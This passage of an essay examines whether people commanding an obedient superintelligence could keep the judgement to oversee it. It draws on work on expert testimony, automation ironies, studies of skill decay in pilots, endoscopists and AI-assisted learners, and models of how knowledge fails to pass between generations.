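| Follower who agrees four times in five regardless | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Copy with different instructions | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Independent adviser as reliable as X | 95% | 5% | 19 |

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence that he is right. The same is true of agreement from anyone who is just as likely to agree with the guru when he is wrong as when he is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

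Exact copies of the superintelligence, however many, are therefore not independent experts. If 20 plans in 1,000 are bad, X endorses 931 good plans and one bad one, and a copy endorses the same 932. If two runs of one system differ by chance, the second could catch a random slip by the first, but it would tend to miss whatever the first was built to overlook.

A copy can do better if it works differently. Goldman allows that a second adviser who starts from the first one's reasons can still add evidence if they look for objections the first never considered. In the flood example, the commanders' own thirty-year rule for forecasts causes the omission, so every copy that follows the rule will repeat it. A copy that never received the rule and was told to look for anything the commanders might later regret would probably find the sinking land, but someone would have to think of giving it those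 instructions.

Human advisers may be no more independent of the machine than its copies are. If a hydrologist learned the subject from the machine and checks every answer with it before a meeting, her agreement with it is not independent evidence that it is right, however sincere she is.

### What a track record can establish

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction that an eclipse of the sun will be visible in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people could not check this when he wrote, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. If someone makes many such predictions and keeps being right, a novice can conclude that they know something, without learning any astronomy. This fills the gap in Socrates's argument, which never considered results.

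Levy answers that people often disagree about the record itself. Studies of the recession that began in 2008 have linked it to extra suicides and cancer deaths, while other evidence suggests that total mortality tends to fall in a recession. If experts can't agree on what happened, a novice can hardly judge whether their predictions came true.

Of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, track records would probably remain the most useful to commanders who had lost their own competence. Commanders could write down the machine's forecasts of next month's grain prices and river levels and compare them with what happens. They would need very little hydrology to do this, but they would need honest records and someone other than the machine to read the river gauge.

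However, a track record builds up slowly when the effects are slow. The machine could make thousands of fifty-year predictions in its first year, but the commanders who heard them would be old or dead before anyone could check them. Success with monthly forecasts is only weak evidence that these long-range predictions are accurate. A good record also shows only that the machine predicts well, not that its plans suit the commanders. The forecasts for the dikes, for example, would have scored perfectly for all thirty years.

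Records can even fail to show who understands a subject. Huang tested this in *Track Records* with a simulation in which every agent can see everyone's complete and correct record. The agents try to work out how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six possible values. Each agent tosses the coin once a round and updates its estimate, and some update more accurately than others. In one version the agents rank each other but form their beliefs alone, while in the other most also shift their beliefs towards those of the agents with the best records.

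Over 100 rounds, learning from the best performers made the group less accurate on average and weakened the link between an agent's reputation and its accuracy. Some agents had good records early on through luck, and the others moved towards their opinions. After that, the predictions were so alike that it was hard to tell good agents from bad ones by their records. When the agents waited 50 rounds before consulting anyone, they were much more accurate.

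The simulation doesn't include a superintelligence, and real advisers do more than guess coin flips. But advisers who all consult the same superintelligence would probably become hard to tell apart in the same way. If they all repeat its forecasts, they all have superb records, and the commanders can't identify the few who could have worked out the answer themselves. To find them, the commanders would have to ask for some predictions made without the machine, and accept that these would be worse.

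### What first-hand skill adds

Judging the order to stock the lake with a foreign fish takes different kinds of knowledge, and some of it requires no training. After two summers, any commander can find out whether the weeds have gone. If somebody wrote down the machine's prediction, the commander can also check whether it was correct.

Understanding a warning takes some study. If the machine explains that the fish will eat the young of other species, the commander has to understand what that would do to the lake over ten years. Someone who has read a little ecology can do this without having worked on a lake, much as Aristotle's educated layman can judge a physician.

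Deciding what the lake is for takes experience of using it. A biologist has no special authority on how much of the catch is worth giving up for clear water. A fisherman may know what the catch means to a village, and someone who has governed a lakeside district may know which people would forgive, a smaller catch or cloudy water. The commander needs some of this experience or must listen to people who have it.

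First-hand skill probably matters most when a plan reads well, nobody has raised a warning, and the commander has to notice what is missing. Someone who has managed lakes is more likely to ask what the fish will eat once the weeds run out. Study might prompt the same question, and none of these philosophers measures how much practice adds. If the order is irreversible, however, somebody has to think of the question before the fish go into the water. The commander could leave this to an adviser with the right experience, but would have to recognise such a person, which Socrates thought only a fellow expert could do.

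## How judgement fades in people who stop doing the work

Some of the first commanders will have enough practical experience to notice what a plan overlooks. One of them might have run a river authority for twenty years before the superintelligence took over its work. In her first year of command, she could read a flood plan and see that it didn't account for silt. Thirty years later, after approving thousands of plans she had no part in drawing up, she might miss the same omission.

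### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how people who monitor automatic machinery lose their skill. In an automated plant, a computer does the routine control while an operator watches it and takes over if it fails. Designers may bring in the computer because they think people are unreliable, and then depend on a person when the plant is behaving strangely.

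Someone who takes over a plant after only watching it run is probably out of practice. Bainbridge argues that even an expert may become inexperienced again this way. An experienced operator changes the plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in one direction and then the other. If the readings swing after the expert takes over, it is hard to tell whether the plant has a fault or the expert has misjudged an adjustment.

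Bainbridge makes a similar argument about knowledge, which people recall efficiently only if they use it often. This is why most adults would struggle with an exam they passed at school. Knowledge of how a process behaves also develops only when people use it and find out whether it worked. The former head of the river authority no longer does either. She would probably still agree that dikes keep silt off the land if somebody mentioned it, but nothing in a plan that omits silt would make her think of it.

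The commander may also get misleading feedback. Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. An obedient machine could hide the effects of a bad order in the same way. As the land behind the dikes sank, the machine would raise the dikes and run the pumps for longer, and she would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

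Even highly motivated people can't watch a machine closely for more than about half an hour if very little happens on its display. Industrial plants sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge calls monitoring an "impossible task" when the computer decides better than the operator. The operator can't check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If they don't, the operator has little reason to trust their own opinion over the computer's, because the plant uses the computer to make decisions that people didn't make well enough. A commander is in a somewhat better position because she can reject a plan whose outcome she doesn't want, but only while she still understands what that outcome would be.

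These losses can make one another worse. With less practice, the commander recalls less and finds fewer faults in the plans she reads. Careful reading then seems to achieve little and takes more effort than it used to, so she switches to summaries and gets even less practice.

Bainbridge's paper contains no experiment of its own, so it doesn't show how long the decline takes. More encouragingly, it describes an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process back to manual. Some people evidently like to keep using their skills, and nobody could stop a commander who wanted to do the same.

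### The speed of forgetting

Tatel and Ackerman estimated how fast people lose unused skills in *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025). They pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports that compared people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a period of disuse. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after roughly six and a half months, and half of the speed they had gained after about thirteen. If judgement fades in the same pattern, a commander will keep answering promptly for some time after her answers have become worse.

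These figures cover skills that involve bodily movement, and judging a flood plan involves almost none. An earlier review by Arthur and colleagues, in 1998, found that people lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones. The newer figures may therefore understate how quickly commanders lose their judgement.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months, and then tested them. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps they had done, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations. American rules allow for this difference. A pilot can go almost two years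 without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but must have flown within the past six months to fly by instruments.

Casner and colleagues conclude that people who have learned hand skills thoroughly can keep them with occasional practice, but that thinking skills need frequent practice however well a person first learned them. If they are right, the commander's twenty years at the river authority offer less protection than one might expect. But the pilots in the 1971 experiment became proficient through a training programme, which is very different from two decades of work.

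### Airline pilots who watch the computer

Casner and colleagues studied what happens to people who stay in a job while a computer does more and more of it, as the commanders would. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. In a simulator, the pilots flew parts of a flight with full automation and other parts with some or all of it switched off.

All 16 pilots had practised flying by hand and navigating by radio beacon during their early training. Eleven still switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to keep their skills sharp. Only two also switched off the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

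The pilots' manual flying skills had lasted well. During arrival and approach, they made about as few serious errors by hand as with the automation, though the group was too small to establish this firmly. They did worse when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two manual conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than ten knots.

Navigation went much worse. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 avoided a significant error. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in locating the point where a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway isn't in sight, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Three descended below the minimum altitude. Yet 15 tuned the beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment. Their more serious errors came from failing to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

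The experimenters then introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would normally have warned the pilots.

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 strayed from their heading |
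| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't follow it up. All five who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times. Pilots whose airlines sometimes had them practise with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest.

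About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight computer on, and 5% of the time when they navigated without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. The correlation between mind-wandering and repeated stall warnings was 0.76.

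Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who kept following the flight in their heads kept their skills, while those who left it to the computer lost them. The researchers tested each pilot only once and had no earlier scores, so they inferred the loss. Pilots whose minds wander easily may always have been worse navigators, and navigating by beacon may be harder than holding a speed. But all 16 pilots reported considerable early training in beacon navigation, so it is hard to explain so many errors without some forgetting.

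Cockpit automation is meant partly to give pilots more time to follow the progress of the flight. An obedient superintelligence would free up even more of its commanders' time. They could spend it thinking about what they want from a river, for example, but the pilots' results suggest that many wouldn't.

### Pilots who stopped flying

Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, studied what pilots forget when they stop flying altogether. Working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, they put 24 airline pilots through a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had not flown for six to twelve months, and eight had not flown for one to two years.

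The pilots had kept their general knowledge. Even those in the last group mostly still understood the principles of flight, the normal course of each phase and the terrain around Phoenix. They had more trouble remembering how the automatic systems worked together, and they often knew what they wanted to find out but not where to find it. Pilots who had been away were also five to eight seconds slower to act on one request from air traffic control. The ability to collect, combine and estimate information seemed to fade more than the ability to plan and predict.

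Eleven of the pilots who had been away returned about five months later and flew the scenarios again. In one scenario, air traffic control makes a request that requires the pilot to work out a rate of climb. Some pilots who had accepted the first time now declined, saying they didn't want to do the math. Of the five who accepted, three estimated the rate wrongly. Declining is safe for pilots who are unsure, but they also miss the practice that would make the next estimate easier.

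A few pilots kept their confidence longer than their skill. One who had been away for more than a year realised that they "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance". Others believed they had done things they had not done. These pilots could compare themselves with their own past ability, but they needed a simulator to see the difference.

Each group had only eight pilots, divided between two types of aircraft, so some of these differences may have existed before anyone stopped flying. Half of the 24 pilots programmed a holding pattern incorrectly, and current pilots did no better at this than the others. Not every gap in knowledge comes from forgetting, so a commander may blame lack of practice for something she never properly learned.

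### Doctors who found fewer growths

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar loss in doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed before they had begun using the software with ones they performed without it afterwards.

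According to HMP Global Learning Network, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before they started using AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This detection rate counts all patients, including those who had nothing to find, so it isn't quite a hit rate. If 40% of patients in both periods had an adenoma, the doctors would have caught 71% of these cases before and 56% afterwards. The drop would be about a fifth for any other share, provided it was the same in both periods. The figures don't include false alarms, so some of the fall could in principle reflect greater caution about calling something a growth.

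The researchers did not assign doctors to AI at random, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the decline. They allowed for the patients' age and sex, which both make a large difference, but they could not allow for everything. A busier schedule, for example, might have left doctors less time to look. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. There is also evidence against deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal for colonoscopy with AI.

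If AI did cause the fall, it did so even though these doctors never stopped performing colonoscopies. They may have kept the ability to recognise an adenoma but begun to search less carefully. That would matter to a commander, because a person can go back to searching carefully much sooner than they can relearn what to look for.

### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

Researchers can measure effort separately from ability by letting people give up. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. They randomly gave some participants an AI assistant that already had the solution to each problem, while the others worked without AI. After several problems, they removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more. Participants could skip any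 problem, and wrong answers had no penalty.

| Experiment | People recruited | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, without earlier AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with an improved design | 667 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 201 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers, so more of the weaker participants stayed in that group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people based on a test everyone took before the assistant appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough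 to be due to chance.

In the second experiment, people in the AI group also reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant, and were less likely to skip a problem than those who had asked for answers. The 12% who reported not using the assistant solved 89%. These groups had scored about equally at the start. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may have been keener to work things out anyway.

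Liu and colleagues suggest that a fast assistant changes how long people expect a task to take. Unaided work then feels harder, so people turn to the assistant again, which makes unaided work feel harder still. This would help explain why a commander who once read whole plans might come to find them unbearable. The experiments didn't test this explanation. The sessions lasted about fifteen minutes, and the final problems came straight afterwards, so the effect might have worn off by the evening. Commanders also have far more reason to persist with a flood plan than online volunteers had to persist with fraction problems.

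Longer experiments point in a similar direction. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Students given an AI tutor scored 48% higher in mathematics practice, but 17% lower than other students in a later exam without it. In another trial, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation. The results may differ because people still do the work themselves when an AI comments on their attempts.

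### Doing the work and judging it

Most of this evidence is about whether people can still do the work, but a commander only has to judge it. She could forget how to design a dike and still recognise a bad plan for one. The pilots' response to the faulty instruments and the doctors' search for adenomas are closer to her task, because both depend on noticing that something is wrong.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a trial by Shen and Tamkin that tested judgement more directly. They gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It focused on whether they could explain the ideas behind the library, read code and find errors in it, which Shen and Tamkin considered the most important skills for overseeing AI-written code. The engineers who had used AI averaged 50%,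 compared with 67% for the others. The AI group had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

Engineers with and without AI differed most in how well they found errors. Those without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, which probably taught them what errors look like. A commander whose plans always come back technically perfect would miss this lesson. But all the engineers were learning something new, so the result is better evidence about never acquiring a skill than about losing one.

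Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Those who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz. Two people had the assistant write the code but then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. If this held more generally, a commander could let the machine do the work and still be able to judge it, provided she kept asking questions. Results from two people can only suggest this. It may also be hard to keep people to such a habit, since in pilot versions of the trial a quarter or more of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

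*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys about checking an AI's answers, conducted over about six months among students and staff at a German institute, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. People remained confident that ChatGPT's answers were right, but on harder problems they became less confident that they could prove it. On the hardest problem, the share who thought the answer was right exceeded the share who got it right by about 35 percentage points.

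These figures are limited evidence because the survey had no comparison group and its membership changed between rounds. Participants reported whether they thought they could check an answer, but nobody tested whether they could. Their loss of confidence might even be a good sign if they had overrated themselves at the start. Hümmer and colleagues suggest a better test, in which people look for deliberate errors in AI solutions.

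Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They review research on automation and find that people who must approve step after step stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also warn that poor oversight can feed into an AI's training. If a commander's machine learns what she wants partly from the plans she approves, her careless approvals will give it false evidence about her wishes, and its later plans may serve her less well. A 2026 paper in the *Academy of Management Review* discusses managers' practical wisdom, which is closer to a commander's judgement than flying or fractions are. That paper is theoretical, and Mitchell and colleagues argue from other people's research without new data.

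Judgement might well last longer than the ability to do the work. Recognising a mistake is often easier than producing a correct plan, and approving plans keeps the commander in some contact with subjects such as rivers and budgets. But if Bainbridge is right that knowledge develops through use and feedback, approving a plan is practice in judging it only when the commander forms her own opinion and later learns whether it was correct. A commander who approves a plan because the last hundred turned out well gets little of this practice.

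None of these studies measured both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate before and after a long period of delegation. To do so, researchers would have to test experienced people on a mix of good and bad plans, let them delegate such work for several years, and then test them again with new plans. They would also need a similar group who kept doing the work, because judgement also changes with age.

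### From months to a lifetime

Most of this evidence covers periods between fifteen minutes and two years, but a commander might hold office for thirty years. The rates that Tatel and Ackerman found can't simply continue for that long. If people lost half of their gains from training over six and a half months and kept losing them at the same rate, they would have none left after thirteen months and would then become worse than they were before training, which is hardly believable.

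If people instead lose half of their remaining gain every six and a half months, they would keep about 8% of it after two years and about one part in 600 after five. This is possible, but it seems too pessimistic for experienced people. Eleven pilots returned to Lubold and colleagues' simulator after at least eleven months away from flying, and ten of them still flew a stable approach to the runway.

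It seems more likely that people lose some kinds of knowledge quickly and others very slowly. After a year or two, the former head of the river authority might be unable to calculate how fast a delta will sink, yet she might remember for decades that rivers build land out of silt. As long as she still thinks of that principle when she reads a plan, she can ask the machine for the calculation. Her hit rate on river plans could then stay fairly high even after she had lost most of her technical skill.

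She could probably recover some of that skill too. During a single simulated flight, the pilots who had been away began to remember things they couldn't recall at the start. But they were back in a cockpit, doing a task in which they kept noticing what they had forgotten. Regulators can also make pilots take a test, and doctors have colleagues who may notice a falling detection rate. A commander might have nobody in a position to test her, and if her confidence outlasts her skill, she won't see any need to be tested.

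Her knowledge could also go out of date even if she forgot nothing. After thirty years, the machine may have moved channels, raised the dikes and changed what farmers grow behind them. She might then judge new plans by an accurate memory of how the delta used to behave. Studies of pilots can't show how serious this problem would be, because a pilot who returns after two years finds much the same aircraft and runways.

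No one has followed experts for decades after they handed nearly all of their thinking to a machine, because machines that could take it over have existed for only a few years. The existing studies suggest that such experts would probably lose some of their competence within the first few years, especially their knowledge of details and their habit of checking. The studies don't show whether a commander who once understood rivers would ever lose so much judgement that her approval had nothing to do with a plan's merit.

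## How knowledge fails to reach the next generation

The former head of the river authority can at least compare a flood plan with what she once knew. Suppose her successor was ten when the superintelligence took over the work of governing, and he takes command from her thirty years later. He can't make that comparison, because he has never drawn up a flood plan or watched one of his own fail.

The second commander, who takes office thirty years after the superintelligence took over, can still ask people who once did the work themselves. The youngest people with twenty years' experience were about forty at the takeover, so they are now about seventy and have been out of practice for three decades. If he also holds office for thirty years, his successor will find hardly anyone alive who ever did work such as running a river authority. That successor will still be able to read everything those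 people wrote, because the superintelligence will have kept all of it.

The records may still leave out much of this skill, because a lot of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or by working beside someone who has it. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "An art which cannot be specified in detail cannot be transmitted by prescription." Polanyi thought that apprentices pick up rules that even the master doesn't know he is following. A superintelligence might be able to put some of those rules into words, but someone would still have to want to learn them and practise until they became a habit.

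Three formal models describe ways that knowledge can fail to reach the next generation. Beginners may lose the work they would have learned from, people may lose their reason to study, or too few learners may remain to make up for what each generation fails to pick up.

### Beginners without work

In Ide's model, everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. An expert needs a set of routine tasks done to produce anything. Machines can do some of them, and the expert hires novices for the rest. A novice who works beside an expert acquires exactly that expert's skill. The least skilled experts can't afford to hire anyone, so each generation learns only from the more skilled experts of the one before.

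In the long run, each generation's output is *s*^θ times the previous generation's, where *s* is the number of novices that each working expert hires. This equals the number of tasks minus the number that machines do. θ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when extremely skilled people are more common. The more novices the best experts take on, the faster their methods spread.

If machines learn to do more of the routine tasks, *s* falls. In Ide's illustration, *s* drops from 1.7 to 1.2 and θ is 0.5, so growth per generation falls from about 30% to about 10%. Output first jumps by 68%, because the machines do the tasks better than novices did and because the novices whom the top experts no longer need go to work for less skilled experts, who can now start producing too. But these novices also learn from worse teachers and become worse teachers themselves. After three generations, output is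 back to roughly what it would have been without the new machines, and after four it is 16% lower.

Everyone in this example still has work, and the damage comes entirely from the change in who teaches the novices. A novice would gladly pay a leading expert for a training place, since it would raise her later income. But she has no money, and she can't borrow against a skill that no lender could inspect or repossess. She can offer only her labour, which the machine has made less valuable. The leading experts therefore have too little reason to keep training places open, even when later generations lose more from the closures than the machines add.

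One limit of Ide's model is that novices copy their teachers perfectly, so skill never declines. It only grows more slowly, as long as each expert trains more than one novice. In the model, automation can also help if it saves experts enough time to run more projects and take on more novices overall, and it does no harm if the automated tasks taught nothing. Early evidence on jobs is mixed. In a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, which Ide cites, firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged. A Danish study found little measurable effect on earnings. Neither study tracked whom young workers learned from next, which is what the model is about.

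A superintelligence would cause much larger changes than those Ide analyses in detail. In the model, if *s* falls below one, some novices find no teacher and growth stops. A machine that can do every routine task would reduce *s* to zero. In reality, production would continue, because the machine would also do the experts' part, which only people can do in the model. The economy could grow quickly while nobody learned anything from anyone, and the commanders couldn't tell this from the growth figures.

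Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the people who check what machines produce. They treat expertise as a stock that people build up through routine work. If machines take over entry-level work, fewer people gain the experience needed to check machines later, which they call the "Missing Junior Loop". Meanwhile, senior professionals turn what they know into data used to train their replacements. As a result, fewer people are able to check machines' work even as there is more of it to check.

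This shortage would arrive late, because the people who check the machine's work in its tenth year would have learned their trade before it existed. A government could abolish every junior post and still have plenty of good checkers for another twenty years. By the time it ran short, the senior people it needed to train new ones would be retiring. Catalini and colleagues think AI could also help, by giving people simulated practice that shortens the path to mastery. If that works well enough, a river authority could do without junior posts and still produce people who understand rivers, though the young would still need a reason to put in the hours.

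### The reason to learn

In Ide's model, novices want to learn, and they compete for the best teachers. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) considers people who are free to learn but have less and less reason to.

The model separates general knowledge, which a whole community shares, from knowledge of a particular case. A doctor, for example, needs to know both how a disease works and what is wrong with a particular patient. Each kind of knowledge makes the other more valuable, and knowledge of the case is worth nothing without general knowledge. People who study their own case also add to what everyone knows, but each contribution is so small that they ignore it and study only as much as is worthwhile for their own case.

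AI then offers accurate advice about each person's case. In the basic version of the model it adds nothing to general knowledge. People get good advice without much study, so they study less, and the community's general knowledge receives fewer contributions. In simplified notation, it changes from one generation to the next as follows:

*X*(next) = 1 / [1/(*X* + *E*) + *D*]

*X* is the precision of general knowledge, or the inverse of the remaining uncertainty. *E* is the precision that people's efforts add, and *D* is the uncertainty that changes in the world add.

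Suppose *X* is 4 and *D* is 0.1. People have to add about 2.67 every generation to keep *X* at 4. If they stop studying, *X* falls to 2.9 after one generation, 2.2 after two and 0.8 after ten. It falls because the knowledge goes out of date, even if nobody forgets anything. For example, what the former head of the river authority knows about the delta would go out of date if the machine kept moving the channels.

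How far general knowledge falls depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it drops by 1%. If the elasticity is above 4, a community with too little general knowledge can lose what it has, because studying one's own case then achieves little, so people study less and general knowledge shrinks further. A community that starts with enough can avoid this as long as the AI's advice is not too accurate. Past a certain accuracy, general knowledge vanishes however much the community started with. People can then be worse off than they were with less accurate advice, because even good advice about a case is useless to them without general knowledge.

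If the elasticity is below 4, there is no trap. General knowledge settles at a positive level, although more accurate AI lowers that level.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured this elasticity, although the whole result depends on it. They expect it to vary a great deal. Doctors and engineers have to keep their licences and can be sued, so they will probably go on learning even if a machine answers most of their questions. This objection seems strong for today's AI but weaker for a superintelligence, because in the model general knowledge shrinks towards zero as the advice approaches perfection, even when the elasticity is low. A licence that requires a fixed amount of study would still work, since people would have to study however little they gained by it. But commanders make the licensing rules, and may not think to require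 a licence for themselves.

There is some evidence that people share less knowledge when they can ask an AI. Kallel and El Louadi point to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. Programmers may have stopped working problems out together or moved those discussions to private channels, where researchers can't count them.

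The literary scholar Hollis Robbins makes a different objection in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. Everyone in the model is alike and makes decisions for a single period, whereas real communities also contain older people whose main work is to preserve knowledge and pass it on. Robbins compares them to the grandmothers who, according to some anthropologists, helped human beings evolve long lives by providing for the young. Such people don't study to solve their own problems, so an AI that solves those problems for them doesn't discourage them from studying. Even a few of them would add to general knowledge in every generation, which would keep it from ever falling to zero.

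This describes the first few decades well, when the former head of the river authority could be one of those grandmothers. But a woman who is seventy in the machine's eightieth year was born after it took over. She can pass on only what she learned in her youth, when she had as little reason to study as everyone else. Older experts would preserve knowledge beyond their own lifetimes only if each found a successor willing to learn it, and a society might have to pay people to learn.

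Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could deliberately make the AI's advice less accurate so that people keep studying. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no company would willingly make its own product worse, and that governments would struggle to agree on a limit. The commanders of a superintelligence could simply order it to give less accurate advice. But they would have to accept worse advice in their own lifetimes to benefit successors they may never meet, and a commander who had never understood the subject would have little idea what those successors would gain.

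### How many learners a skill needs

Even eager learners with good teachers usually pick up less than the teacher knows. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried to explain the archaeology of Tasmania by working out when a community can make up for this. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Over the following millennia, Tasmanians appear to have given up bone tools and several other complicated technologies, while their stone tools improved slightly. Henrich argues that the technologies were lost because the island had too few people to learn from one another.

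In the model, every learner copies the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The typical shortfall is α, and β measures how widely the learners' results vary. If *N* people are learning, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

In Henrich's formula, the average learner falls short of the person they copied by α − 0.577β, where the 0.577 comes from the lopsided bell curve he uses for the results. But the best of *N* learners is ahead of the average by about β ln *N*, and the next generation will copy that learner. Skill holds steady or improves if this lead is at least as large as the shortfall. Doubling the number of learners adds only about 0.69β to the lead.

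The minimum number of learners needed to maintain a skill is *e*^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 83 for a skill with α/β = 5 and about 616 for a harder one with α/β = 7. If twelve commanders were training fifty people from whom they would choose their successors, and nobody else studied the subject, there would be too few learners to maintain either skill.

| People learning | Change per generation if α/β = 5 | Change per generation if α/β = 7 |
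|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.4β | −6.4β |
| 12 | −1.9β | −3.9β |
| 50 | −0.5β | −2.5β |
| 83 | 0 | −2.0β |
| 616 | +2.0β | 0 |
| 1,000 | +2.5β | +0.5β |

With fifty learners and the easier skill, the average falls by about 0.5β a generation, or 0.4 standard deviations among the learners. Each generation could miss a decline that small, but after three generations it comes to about 1.2 standard deviations. Each learner has about a 1 in 150 chance of surpassing the best teacher, so the chance that at least one of the fifty does is only 29%. With the harder skill, the average falls five times as fast.

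These ratios are only illustrations, because nobody has measured α and β for judging flood plans. The ratio is probably high when learners wait decades to find out whether they were right, since they have few chances to correct a mistake they copied.

*N* counts everyone who learns the skill from the same pool of people, not just those who will rule. A council of twelve that chooses its members from a thousand working hydrologists has an *N* of about a thousand, but this would fall to about twelve if the members taught only their own children and the rest of society had stopped learning about rivers. In this model, a small ruling group can keep its skill if many people outside it go on practising, but it would lose that protection if the wider society became enfeebled.

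In the model, skill keeps falling because each generation copies the one before and so starts from a lower level. A superintelligence could also remove this cause of decline. If every generation learned from a machine that retained all its knowledge, each would fall short of the same fixed standard, so the successors might be mediocre judges but wouldn't get steadily worse. That assumes they make the effort to learn, which people in Acemoglu and colleagues' model have little reason to do.

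*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) strongly criticises Henrich's model, mainly for assuming that everybody copies the most skilled person. In the paper's simulations, the number of learners made no difference to skill when people copied only a parent or followed the most common behaviour. When people copied someone at random, the number mattered only within a certain range of population sizes. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents, at least at first. An earlier paper by Vaesen, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, also questioned the model's assumptions about how skill varies between learners.

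Henrich had considered the case where a share *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent. The formula above is then multiplied by *p*, and the threshold stays the same. But this assumes that copying a parent loses nothing on average, which is odd because copying anyone else in the model usually loses something. The archaeology is also disputed. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, a reply to Henrich, argues that models of this kind contradict the evidence from known hunter-gatherer groups.

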